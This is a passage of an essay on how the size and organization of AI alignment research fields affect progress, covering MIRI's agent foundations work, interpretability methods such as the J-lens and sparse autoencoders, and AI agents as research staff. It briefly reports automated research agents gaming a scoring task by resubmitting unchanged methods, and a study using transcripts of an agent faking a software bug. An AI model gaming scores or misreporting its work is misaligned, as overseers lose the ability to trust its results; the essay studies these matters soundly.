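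In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant realized that both goals were special cases of a single requirement, that no gambler should be able to win without limit. He told everyone at the office, and Taylor was the first to point out that they could meet the requirement if traders changed their orders gradually as prices changed. A trader who buys at any price below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or more is active at every price. If his orders change gradually, there is some price at which he neither buys nor sells. The exception is a trader who still wants to buy at $1 or sell at $0, and he cannot profit at those prices. Garrabrant and Taylor had the core of the theory that day, and tidying it up took another six months.

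Garrabrant had the central idea alone, but only after more than two years among the few people able to correct him. This fits the view that a theorist can manage with a handful of colleagues to talk to. He also says he was very lucky to meet Demski. In a larger field, two people interested in the same unusual problem would probably have found each other through papers or seminars, but in one this small they could have lived in the same city for years without knowing of each other. Even if a theorist needs only one good critic, the field must be large or well organized enough for the theorist to find one.

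A few other researchers have built on the theory of logical induction. Demski worked out what it implies about how rational people should change their minds. In 2023 he, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer used related ideas in a theory of how an agent with limited computing power should make decisions. Machine-learning engineers had little use for logical induction, and its inventors did not expect them to. The inventors valued it because nobody had previously been able to give a satisfactory account of probabilities for mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved.

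### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant published finite factored sets as sole author in 2021, while working at MIRI. The theory is a way to infer, from probabilities alone, which of two things came first.

Suppose someone sends a message one digit at a time. Each digit is a 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise a 0, and noise flips 30 per cent of the digits on the way. An observer has the digits at both ends but does not know which end sent them. When she compares them, she finds that 30 per cent of the 1s and 30 per cent of the 0s at the sender's end differ from their counterparts, compared with about 10 per cent of the 1s and 63 per cent of the 0s at the receiver's end. The errors are independent of what was sent but not of what arrived, so she can infer the direction of the message, provided the independence is not a coincidence.

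The usual method, which represents causes as arrows between given variables, cannot determine the direction of causation from the digit sent and the digit received alone. Garrabrant's method also uses variables constructed from these two, such as whether the digits differ. In his terms, a set of independent factors fixes everything about a situation, and the history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. Here the factors are the digit sent and whether noise flipped it. The history of the digit sent contains only the first factor, while the history of the digit received contains both.

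In 2024 Garrabrant and five co-authors generalized the theory to relate descriptions of one system at different levels of detail. One person had chosen the definitions and a larger team then extended them, as one would expect if the early work on a theory is the hardest to divide among researchers.

### MIRI's private research

In 2017 MIRI began a programme in which researchers wrote software to test their ideas. They hoped to replace gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, with a method that produced systems people could understand and control. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, expected the work to benefit from more staff. He wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician, but that engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new programme. MIRI set out to hire ten researchers in 2018 and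 2019, and had added two by late 2018.

MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a particular reason to release them. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) explained that an insight into controlling an AI system might also help someone build a more powerful one, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights were dangerous. Researchers who worried about this had avoided whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time, and many who read MIRI's papers misunderstood their purpose anyway.

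Soares also argued from history, writing that relatively small communities often make this kind of conceptual progress and that the people who did early scientific work were often solitary or isolated. Like any list of successful loners, this evidence leaves out those who failed. His main example even supports publication. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell could later condense them into a few equations only because he was able to read Faraday's work.

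Soares expected that the policy would bring MIRI less feedback from researchers elsewhere, give it fewer chances to try out possible recruits, and make it harder to raise money. He thought the gain in speed would be worth it.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that the programme had "largely failed". Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares could not say whether it had failed because they carried it out badly, because the subject was too difficult or because the underlying theory was wrong. Lack of money does not seem to have been the reason, since MIRI spent more than $7.4 million that year.

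The difficulty of the problem could explain the failure just as well as isolation could. MIRI's goal was extremely ambitious, and nobody working in public has produced such a replacement for gradient descent either. The researchers also had one another to talk to, so the episode is at most evidence about groups that cut themselves off from their field, not about people who work alone. Soares thought the work was moving too slowly to be finished before somebody built an AI system as capable as a person, but few theories in mathematics or physics would have met such a deadline.

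Secrecy may still have contributed to the causes he listed. If the theory was wrong, a reader with no stake in it might have noticed sooner, as Katz and Illusie did with the gap in Wiles's proof. Secrecy also made the failure less useful. Outsiders can learn very little from MIRI's programme, including whether another group should try again, whereas mathematicians could reuse ideas from a stalled Polymath project because all its work was public.

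MIRI's public work from the same period is not a fair comparison, because staff chose which results to publish and MIRI warned that these were not representative of its research. MIRI singled out two theories as its most interesting public work of 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is about how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is exactly true. The published theories may look better only because MIRI held back the weaker ones, or those it considered riskier.

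The most direct evidence is one insider's account. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024), who worked on MIRI's agent foundations team, wrote that secretive research lacks the feedback of public research. His impression was that this slowed the research significantly, although some people at MIRI disagreed. He also found it hard to see how secret work could do any good, because it was never clear to him what would happen if MIRI discovered something important.

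MIRI's researchers may have benefited more from close contact with each other than from keeping their work secret from outsiders. During the pandemic, many of them lived and worked together in small groups in the countryside, and a good number found that research moved faster. They changed course more often, and the biggest change was to abandon the programme begun in 2017. If close contact helped, it was partly because they could see sooner that their main project was not working.

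### After the team left MIRI

MIRI (2024) says it began to retreat from alignment research in late 2020. By 2023 its priorities were policy and public communication. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explained that its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments seemed more open than before to halting the development of AI more capable than people. The agent foundations team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI had not tried to expand it.

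The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in that month's newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, the team's original sponsors, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough. Their doubts were more about time than quality. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, later called the team a clear success whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

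The team's departure is a small test of the survival claim. Theorists do not lose a laboratory when they lose an employer, and Demski continued to work on whether an agent that modifies itself will keep its safe properties. But he had spent much of the first half of 2024 dealing with MIRI's decision, applying for grants and looking for a job, and he asked readers to support him through subscriptions on Patreon. Someone who was helping the former members set up an organization commented on MIRI's June newsletter that they would be better off outside an institution that had little hope in their work. The same person later reported that a new network, AFFINE, had applied for money on behalf of several of them but received relatively little, and that they would probably have to keep applying separately.

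The research continued after the group ended, but in a weaker form. Garrabrant had joined the field through MIRI's study groups, workshops and summer programme. Independent researchers who depend on short grants are less able to run such activities.

### A field between mathematics and science

Agent foundations also has an unusual difficulty with evidence. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) argues that the field is neither mathematics nor science. Mathematicians can study any consistent set of definitions, whether or not it describes anything real, whereas Altair wants to understand agents, which are real. But he studies them by reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems, and he has never felt that an experiment would help.

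He gives several reasons. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and creating one to study it could be fatal. Present AI systems do not behave in the way he is trying to explain. He also thinks people already have enough information about agents but have not understood it, just as the axioms of arithmetic determine whether a conjecture is true before anyone has proved it. His model is the theory of computation, in which Alan Turing worked out the limits of computers in 1936 without first building one.

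If Altair is right, neither proofs nor experiments can show whether a definition of an agent is good, and researchers can rely only on the judgement of other people who understand the problem.

A reader who does not work on AI safety objected in the comments. People are already fairly intelligent and behave like agents in some respects but not in others, and researchers can test present AI systems cheaply. The reader argued that a theory of agents that applies to neither people nor present AI systems is unlikely to apply to the first dangerous one. Most elegant mathematics never describes anything in the world, the reader added, and people remember only the exceptions. Computation may be one of these exceptions, but its unusual tidiness is little evidence about whether agency is tidy too. Another reader replied that thought had produced many of science's basic concepts, including relativity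 and information theory, and that these successes were valuable enough to justify many failures. The critic answered that scientists had accepted such ideas only after comparing them with observations.

The critic has the stronger argument about Turing. Turing arrived at his definition of computation by analysing what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper, so he did compare it with something that existed. Alonzo Church and others had also defined computation in quite different ways, and all the definitions turned out to cover the same functions. This convinced mathematicians that the concept did not depend on one person's approach. Agent foundations lacks this kind of confirmation, because its researchers have several formal accounts of agents but have not shown that these describe the same concept.

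Agreement of this kind requires people who work separately, because two colleagues who develop a definition together will naturally agree about it. This is a reason for a theoretical field to have several independent groups, even if each is tiny.

Agent foundations therefore resembles philosophy more than pure mathematics in its need for critics, at least while researchers are still choosing definitions. Philosophers had long found it plausible that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963, a three-page paper by Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified true belief but, intuitively, lacks knowledge. The need for critics may partly explain Kenna and Berche's relatively high threshold for philosophy and theology.

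The comparison has limits. Philosophers still disagree about knowledge, so having many critics does not guarantee an answer. Researchers in agent foundations can sometimes do better by turning an intuition into an exact test. Garrabrant stated what a good algorithm should do with unpredictable statements, and could then prove whether a proposal passed. Choosing the test took philosophical judgement, but the rest was mathematics, and two or three people were enough to do it.

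### More researchers, or better ones

People who want the field to succeed disagree about whether more researchers are what it needs most. Altair wants as many researchers in agent foundations as there were nuclear physicists or cosmologists. The researcher Matt MacDermott also wants many people, with expertise in many subjects, hoping that a small fraction of them will discover something fundamental. He considers the problem promising partly because so few people have worked on it. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update made a similar point, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. On this view, the slow progress so far is weak evidence of how hard the problem is.

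Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who discussed the field's future with MacDermott, puts more weight on what he calls "pockets of deep expertise". He thinks much scientific progress comes from small groups that spend years building specialized knowledge. Outsiders find such groups hard to assess, because a group may have solved three parts of a problem and be stuck on the fourth, and because many people who claim deep expertise are mistaken or dishonest. He recommends that funders act like venture capitalists and back a wide range of very specific projects, expecting results to vary enormously.

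MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel both want variety, but they differ over how to use an extra salary. MacDermott's argument favours spending it on a newcomer from another discipline, while Gietelink Oldenziel's favours keeping a promising group together for longer. Nora Ammann, the third participant in their discussion, also wanted many perspectives, but stressed that their proponents must stay in contact with one another and with more practical alignment work. Otherwise the field may gain people who are fascinated by agency but never connect it to the risks from AI.

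More researchers will help less if the problem has to be solved in sequence. Soares suspected that researchers cannot clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others. Suppose there are ten such steps and each takes a group two years. Ten groups each taking a different step would still need twenty years, because nine of them would have nothing to build on until the earlier steps were done. Ten groups working on the same step might finish it sooner, especially if they tried different definitions, but the other groups would have to recognize and adopt the successful definition before they could all move on.

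John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on natural abstractions, argued in 2024 that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are tractable, not because solving them would make powerful AI safe. A newcomer may start with a central problem, make no progress for months, see others receive money and praise for easier work, and switch to that. Wentworth thought that people with stronger technical skills, at about the level of a postdoctoral physicist, would be less likely to give up. If he is right, a field can grow quickly while the number of people working on its hardest questions barely changes.

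Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees nearly the opposite danger. According to the organizers' summary, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), he argued in a keynote that many theoretical proposals have little connection with how companies train and deploy AI systems. He thinks theory is most useful when it addresses something practitioners care about, makes predictions they can test, and offers solutions they can afford to implement.

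Shah's advice would give theorists some of the outside checks that Altair's approach lacks. It would also add to the pressure that worries Wentworth, because a theorist who must satisfy practitioners has a reason to avoid questions about systems that don't exist yet. The underlying disagreement is about whether dangerous AI systems would resemble present ones closely enough for success with present systems to be evidence about them. If the resemblance is that close, theorists can draw on a very large number of empirical critics instead of relying only on one another.

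Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that any of these remedies will work. They think people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before trying to align AI systems more capable than themselves. If they are right, adding more researchers without such enhancement would not be enough, however the field organized them.

### Attempts to enlarge the field

In 2022 the AI company Conjecture ran Refine, a three-month programme in London for five people who might develop original approaches to alignment. Adam Shimi, who ran it, concluded that it had not achieved its aim of producing researchers with new and relevant agendas. But one participant, Tamsin Leake, went on to found Orthogonal, one of the field's only three active organizations by McAleese's count.

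Other efforts give existing and prospective researchers more contact with each other. Altair's organization, Dovetail Research, has a fellowship for people who want to try agent foundations. Iliad, which organizes conferences on the mathematics of alignment, planned a five-day meeting for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in its series on agent foundations. That is over four times the number McAleese counted at the three organizations, so the field evidently also includes academics, students and independent researchers outside them. The meeting is still much smaller than the London workshop at which Shah spoke in the same week, which had more than 200 participants from research and policy.

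MacDermott has suggested a different way to recruit. Training programmes usually place newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, who are scarce. He would instead send junior people who know the alignment literature to work with senior scientists in fields such as information theory, and have each pair look for a connection between their fields. Gietelink Oldenziel expects established academics to join only if they find the problem interesting and think their own methods could solve it. A formal statement of the problem would help by letting specialists see whether their methods apply without first reading years of forum posts.

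The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is trying to supply such statements. Its Alignment Project, which funds outside research, has published lists of open problems. One of these, *Learning Theory*, separates established problems from new questions on which AISI knows of no earlier work. Several concern singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that uses geometry to study models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Another, which builds on Kosoy's research, is to find a way to favour simple hypotheses that also lets an agent calculate good plans in a reasonable time, so that proofs about its behaviour would apply to machines that people can build.

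These lists divide up a field's work as Tao's blueprint divided up a single proof, but much less exactly. A contributor to Tao's project knew which lemma to prove, whereas some of AISI's questions are about which quantities would be worth measuring. The institute also connects theory closely to the training of present AI systems, as Shah recommends, so its funding may advance the theory of machine learning more than the study of what an agent is.

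New groups have also appeared. AIXI Labs is named after AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. Its founders want to strengthen the technical case that AI far more capable than people would be dangerous, and to develop ways to reduce the danger. Andrew Saxe leads Principia, a London research programme that studies mathematical models of how neural networks learn. It advertised for two or three research fellows on six-month contracts that it might extend. Six months may be enough to solve a problem that someone else has stated precisely, but it is a short time to find the right definitions. Garrabrant worked on logical induction for nearly two years before he had even an ugly algorithm that passed his first test.

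## Empirical interpretability and how its needs differ

Interpretability researchers can test an idea much sooner than Garrabrant could, because the neural networks they study already exist. They can run a network on any input, record its activations, change some of them and see how the output changes. To do this they need a model, computers to run it on and tools that somebody has to build. The steps of a recent study show that not all of this requires a large group.

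### One study, step by step

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to find concepts that Anthropic's Claude models use but do not write down. Suppose someone asks a model, "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can answer "eight", although neither the question nor the answer contains the word "spider". Gurnee and colleagues wanted to read such intermediate steps from the activations and check that the models use them.

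They could do this only because they worked at Anthropic. Researchers need a model's weights to record its activations and trace how changing an activation would affect the output, and Anthropic does not give Claude's weights to its customers.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token, and each layer of the network updates the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next. Applying the same conversion to a list from an early layer often produces nonsense, because early layers store information in a different form.

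Gurnee and colleagues corrected for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. If h is the list of numbers at some layer and h_final is the list after the last layer, the Jacobian, ∂h_final/∂h, is a table of how much a slight change in each number in h would change each number in h_final. They averaged it over 1,000 prompts to keep the general effects of a change and drop those specific to one context. Multiplying h by this average puts it roughly in the form of h_final, which the usual conversion turns into a ranked list of words. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a test with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. In a small open model with 34 layers, "spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24.

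The calculation takes fairly little compute. For each prompt, the researchers need one backward pass for every number in the list. A backward pass works out how an output depends on everything before it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Anthropic asked to review the study, found that ten short prompts seem to be enough (*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*). In a model with lists of 3,584 numbers, ten prompts require about 36,000 backward passes, compared with about 3.6 million for 1,000 prompts.

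Researchers then have to work out what each direction in the activations means. This takes much more work with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits activations into thousands or millions of unlabeled features. A person or a language model has to look at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. The J-lens avoids this step because each of its directions already corresponds to a token.

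Interpreting the words can still be difficult. Gurnee and colleagues told a Claude model not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The concept nearly always appeared in the readout anyway, and "damn" appeared in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent in an earlier version of the model without assistant training. They tentatively suggest that the model was registering its failure to suppress the concept. But they have not shown that the failure produced the word, and the instruction alone might have. Choosing between these explanations takes experience, and extra assistants would not help much.

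The causal tests are easier to divide among researchers, since one person can run them on arithmetic while another runs them on poetry or foreign languages. To test whether the model used "spider" to reach its answer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped only the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps between countries, such as France and China, were less reliable. *J-Space* reports that they produced the appropriate new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The study has 16 authors and lists three of them as core contributors. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the other 13, had earlier worked with just one co-author to study how models add numbers.

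In a further experiment, the researchers used 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's own training environments to teach Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about honesty and other principles if someone interrupted a task to ask. They then gave it transcripts in which an AI agent had faked a software bug, and asked it for a progress report without asking it to reflect. Its dishonesty score was 0.07, down from 0.25 before the training. When they removed 176 directions for words related to ethics, the score rose to 0.22, which suggests that most of the improvement depended on those directions. An outsider could try something similar on an open model but could not repeat this experiment exactly.

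Replication needed the fewest people. Nanda reports that he reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights. A software developer tried the method on a laptop, using models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, and reports in *JLence* that five of six main findings held. Fitting the full lens took about 90 seconds for the smallest model and 20 minutes for the largest.

The developer did not reproduce the finding that the J-lens directions matter especially for reasoning. Removing them from a 9-billion-parameter model lowered its score on multi-step problems by 36 per cent, but removing random directions lowered it by 32 per cent. The developer suspects that the effect appears only in larger models. The failure is weak evidence against the original result, because the developer used a simpler method of removal and worked from a blog post about the study, and nobody has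 reviewed the code.

The table gives a rough judgement of what each step requires. It includes SAEs for comparison.

| Step | Money | Specialists | Many hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Enormous to train a leading model, little to download an open one | Few, if the model is open | No |
| Fitting a J-lens | Little to moderate | One or two | No |
| Training a full set of SAEs | A great deal | Several engineers | No |
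| Labelling | Little for a J-lens, more for SAEs | To judge unclear cases | Yes for SAEs, though language models can do much of it |
| Causal tests | Moderate | To design the tests | Yes |
| Replication on an open model | Little | One may be enough | No |

### Sharing the expensive parts

Interpretability has high fixed costs, but one organization can often cover them for everyone. In 2024, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for the company's open Gemma 2 models. They reported that the project used over 20 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes, or 20 million gigabytes, of activations. Any student could then download SAEs that a university group could not have afforded to train.

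The J-lens spread the same way. Anthropic released its code, and Neuronpedia fitted lenses for dozens of open models and published them on its website. A small group can therefore use these lenses and go straight to the causal tests, much as a mathematician can build on other people's lemmas.

Groups outside the companies still depend on which models the companies release. If an effect appears only in very large models, someone with a laptop cannot tell whether it exists. A mathematician who distrusts a proof can check that same proof, but an interpretability researcher who distrusts a result about Claude usually has to check it on a different model. If the result does not replicate, the original claim may be wrong, or the two models may differ.

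Small groups also benefit from readers in other fields. Gurnee and colleagues took their hypothesis from a theory of human consciousness, which holds that information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a "global workspace" that many parts of the brain can access. Two of the theory's developers, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, contributed to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic had plenty of computers, but it still needed a few people who knew the theory well enough to judge the comparison.

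### The rush into sparse autoencoders

SAEs are the best case for asking whether a larger field makes faster progress, because so many people adopted them at once. Researchers wanted them because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. An SAE represents a list of activations, x, as a combination of feature directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. In the basic version, training makes

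‖x − Σfᵢdᵢ‖² + λΣfᵢ

as small as possible. The squared term measures how badly the features reproduce the activations, and the term with λ penalizes the use of many features at once. If training succeeds, each x is a combination of only a few features.

In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors showed that the method found readable features in small language models. A month later Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In May 2024 the company published up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. OpenAI announced 16 million from GPT-4 in June, and Gemma Scope followed that summer.

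In early 2025, Kantamneni and four co-authors compared SAEs with simpler methods on 113 classification tasks and found no consistent advantage for SAEs. In March, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They had built detectors for users who intended harm and tested them on kinds of prompts not seen in training. A linear probe, which learns a single direction from labelled examples, did almost perfectly. Detectors that used a few SAE features did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority.

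Members of the team later published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommended starting from a concrete safety problem and using whatever tool worked. *Pragmatic interpretability*, in the online version of Arb Research's 2025 survey (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety), estimates that 30 to 60 FTEs were working this way. The survey's estimate for sparse coding was still higher, so researchers did not abandon SAEs as soon as a leading team did.

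By 2026 SAEs had become one tool among several. Nanda expects the J-lens to be about as useful as SAEs for auditing models, and easier to make. Gurnee and colleagues consider the two methods complementary. SAEs can find concepts that have no one-word name, or that a model never puts into words, whereas the J-lens is largely limited to single tokens.

### Whether numbers helped

The episode may show that a large field corrects itself quickly. Google DeepMind changed its priorities eighteen months after Cunningham's paper. By then, several organizations had trained SAEs on different models, so it was hard to blame the poor results on one badly trained tool. The most influential criticism came from a team that had invested heavily in the method. By comparison, Mochizuki's readers still disagree about his proof after 14 years.

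But the field may have been slow because so many people were doing the same thing. Linear probes were already several years old in 2023, and comparing them with SAEs did not require SAEs with millions of features. For much of 2023 and 2024, the leading laboratories were training larger SAEs and publishing striking examples. This resembles Louis and Dubova's simulations, where communities that copied more had worse best theories. Researchers judged features mainly by whether people could understand them, which did not show whether the features were more useful than a simpler tool.

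An earlier comparison might not have persuaded many people, because supporters could have said that larger or better SAEs would win. Gemma Scope made that harder to argue, and the negative results appeared within eight months of its release. The people who trained the SAEs therefore contributed to the test, even if most of them had hoped for a different result.

The tests took few people. Kantamneni's paper had five authors and Smith's had eight, two of whom also worked on Kantamneni's. A much smaller field with the same public tools could probably have found the problem just as soon, if somebody had thought to compare SAEs with probes. The large field seems to have helped mainly by producing the tools, and researchers' enthusiasm for one approach probably delayed the comparison. This is a judgement about a single episode, and nobody can test how a smaller field would have done.

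### What a feature is

Experiments have not settled what a feature is supposed to be. Researchers use the word to mean a concept a person can recognize, a direction in the activations, or a unit the model uses in its calculations. In the best examples, all three are the same thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is a direction that responds to the bridge, and strengthening it made Claude talk about the bridge constantly.

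The three meanings often refer to different things. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30 per cent of a large SAE's features were shared between runs. If features were the model's own units, one would expect more overlap. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the features of the first, and it split a feature for Einstein into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Either description might be right, and the SAE's training gives no reason to prefer one.

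The J-lens has a similar problem. It treats the model's vocabulary as a list of the model's concepts, although Nanda thinks it highly unlikely that vocabulary entries and concepts match one to one. For example, many models write 22 as two digits but probably have a single representation of the number. Even a correct list of concepts might not be enough. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model connects them. They also have no principled definition to separate the concepts a model is reasoning with from the words it is about to write.

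Interpretability researchers therefore lack an agreed definition of their central concept, just as researchers in agent foundations do. Running the existing methods on more models will mostly produce more lists of candidate features. Interpretability researchers do have one advantage, which is that they can use two definitions of a feature to predict what will happen when they change a model's activations, and see which predictions are better. But someone still has to think of the definitions, and a few good critics may help more with that than another fifty experimenters.

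### AI agents as research staff

AI agents are already reducing the number of people that some kinds of alignment research need. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten faults, such as deception and flattery, out of small models. This was not interpretability research, but it had a similar structure, with a quick experiment that ended in a numerical score.

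Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor and posted the result on a forum the others could read. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven faults that people had worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

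The comparison is biased towards the agents, because they could learn from each result and try again, while the researchers submitted one idea and never saw how it performed. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck will have raised it. But the difference in price is hard to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so five agents could work for 48 hours for $960, excluding the cost of processors. The same money would pay for a little over six hours of one researcher's time.

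The agents also seemed to benefit from having colleagues. In a test on flattery, they closed 23.3 per cent of the gap with the forum and 17.1 per cent without it. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance. On flattery, 98 per cent of the agents' methods had the model learn from its own non-flattering answers, an approach they knew from the literature. This lack of variety did not obviously hurt them, since runs with more varied ideas scored no better. But variety matters less when anyone can calculate the score, because an agent can see at once whether an unfashionable method has worked.

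Agents did much worse when nobody could give them such a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional computing for experiments. One question was how to control the personality that a language model adopts, and the other was how to detect that a model is receiving unfamiliar data. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

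The agents did all the engineering without help, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered this question had expected them to get stuck. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the authors later criticized, but the agents added caveats instead of changing direction.

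The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work and had already answered the same question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, and they plan to test newer models. The result may not hold for long. For now, it suggests that agents can replace many of the people who run interpretability experiments before they replace those who decide which experiments are worth running.

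Making experiments easier to run may even increase the need for critics. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score by chance. They could define this as cheating because the task had clear rules, but nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether an agent has correctly explained what a feature means. Three people with a hundred agents might produce as many experiments as a large laboratory once did, but be far too few to judge them.

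### An invented example with ten new posts

Suppose a funder can pay for ten new researchers in each field and must choose between one group of ten, five pairs, and ten isolated individuals. We can use Kenna and Berche's model to compare these options, but we have to guess which university discipline each field resembles. The quality scores below are invented, and only the thresholds come from the British data.

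In this model, a researcher working alone has a quality of 40. Quality rises evenly with each additional colleague until it reaches 100 at the upper critical mass, N_c, and then stays there. Physics, with an N_c of about 25, can stand in for interpretability because the data for computer science gave no clear threshold. Agent foundations might resemble pure mathematics, with an N_c of 4, or philosophy, with an N_c of 19. Using the physics figure, each colleague adds 60/24, or 2.5 points, so each researcher in a group of ten has a quality of 40 + 9 × 2.5 = 62.5, and the group's total is 625. The table gives the totals for all ten researchers, including when they are split into two groups of five.

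| Arrangement | Interpretability, if like physics | Agent foundations, if like philosophy | Agent foundations, if like pure mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten individuals | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Five pairs | 425 | 433 | 600 |
| Two groups of five | 500 | 533 | 1,000 |
| One group of ten | 625 | 700 | 1,000 |

If agent foundations resembles pure mathematics, the funder loses nothing by setting up two groups of five instead of one group of ten, and gets two independent attempts at the problem. If it resembles philosophy, splitting the group lowers the total by nearly a quarter, and pairs are hardly better than individuals. The case for spreading theorists across groups of two or three therefore depends on the field resembling mathematics, which seems doubtful while it is still choosing its definitions.

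The lower critical mass, N_k, determines where an eleventh post should go. A newcomer to a large group always adds 100. In the new group of ten, she would add 107 if the field is like philosophy, where N_k is 9.5, but only 90 if it is like physics, where N_k is 12.5. If agent foundations is like philosophy and interpretability is like physics, the funder should enlarge the agent foundations group but send the interpretability researcher to a larger group.

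Starting a new interpretability group may be a mistake. Ten people who join an existing group of 15 raise its total by 1,375 (from 1,125 to 2,500), more than twice what they would achieve in a group of their own. Agent foundations has no group that large to join, since the largest McAleese counted had five people. If the field is like philosophy, ten people would add 1,033 by joining a group of five, compared with 700 by forming a separate group.

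The example assumes that a lone mathematician has a quality of 40, but the British data include no group that small. N_c could be as low as one, in which case a lone mathematician would have a quality of 100 and all four arrangements would be equally good.

There are also reasons not to apply a model of university groups to a whole field. The model leaves out colleagues elsewhere, although Waldinger's results suggest that distant co-authors can matter more than local colleagues. Ten theorists in different places who read one another's drafts every week might do better than ten in one building who work on unrelated problems. The model also counts access to equipment as part of each researcher's individual strength. An interpretability researcher who joins Anthropic gains access to Claude's weights as well as colleagues, and a funder who attributed all the improvement in the researcher's work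 to the colleagues would expect too much from a new group elsewhere.

Kenna and Berche could also treat the rest of a discipline as fixed, because adding ten people to one physics department hardly changes physics. Ten new posts would add about 8 per cent to the interpretability researchers in McAleese's table, but would more than double the number of researchers at active agent foundations organizations. They would change who is available to referee papers, train students and propose rival definitions, which the totals don't show. A funder who put all ten people in one group might get better work from each of them, but the field would still lack a second group that could arrive at the same definition of an agent independently.
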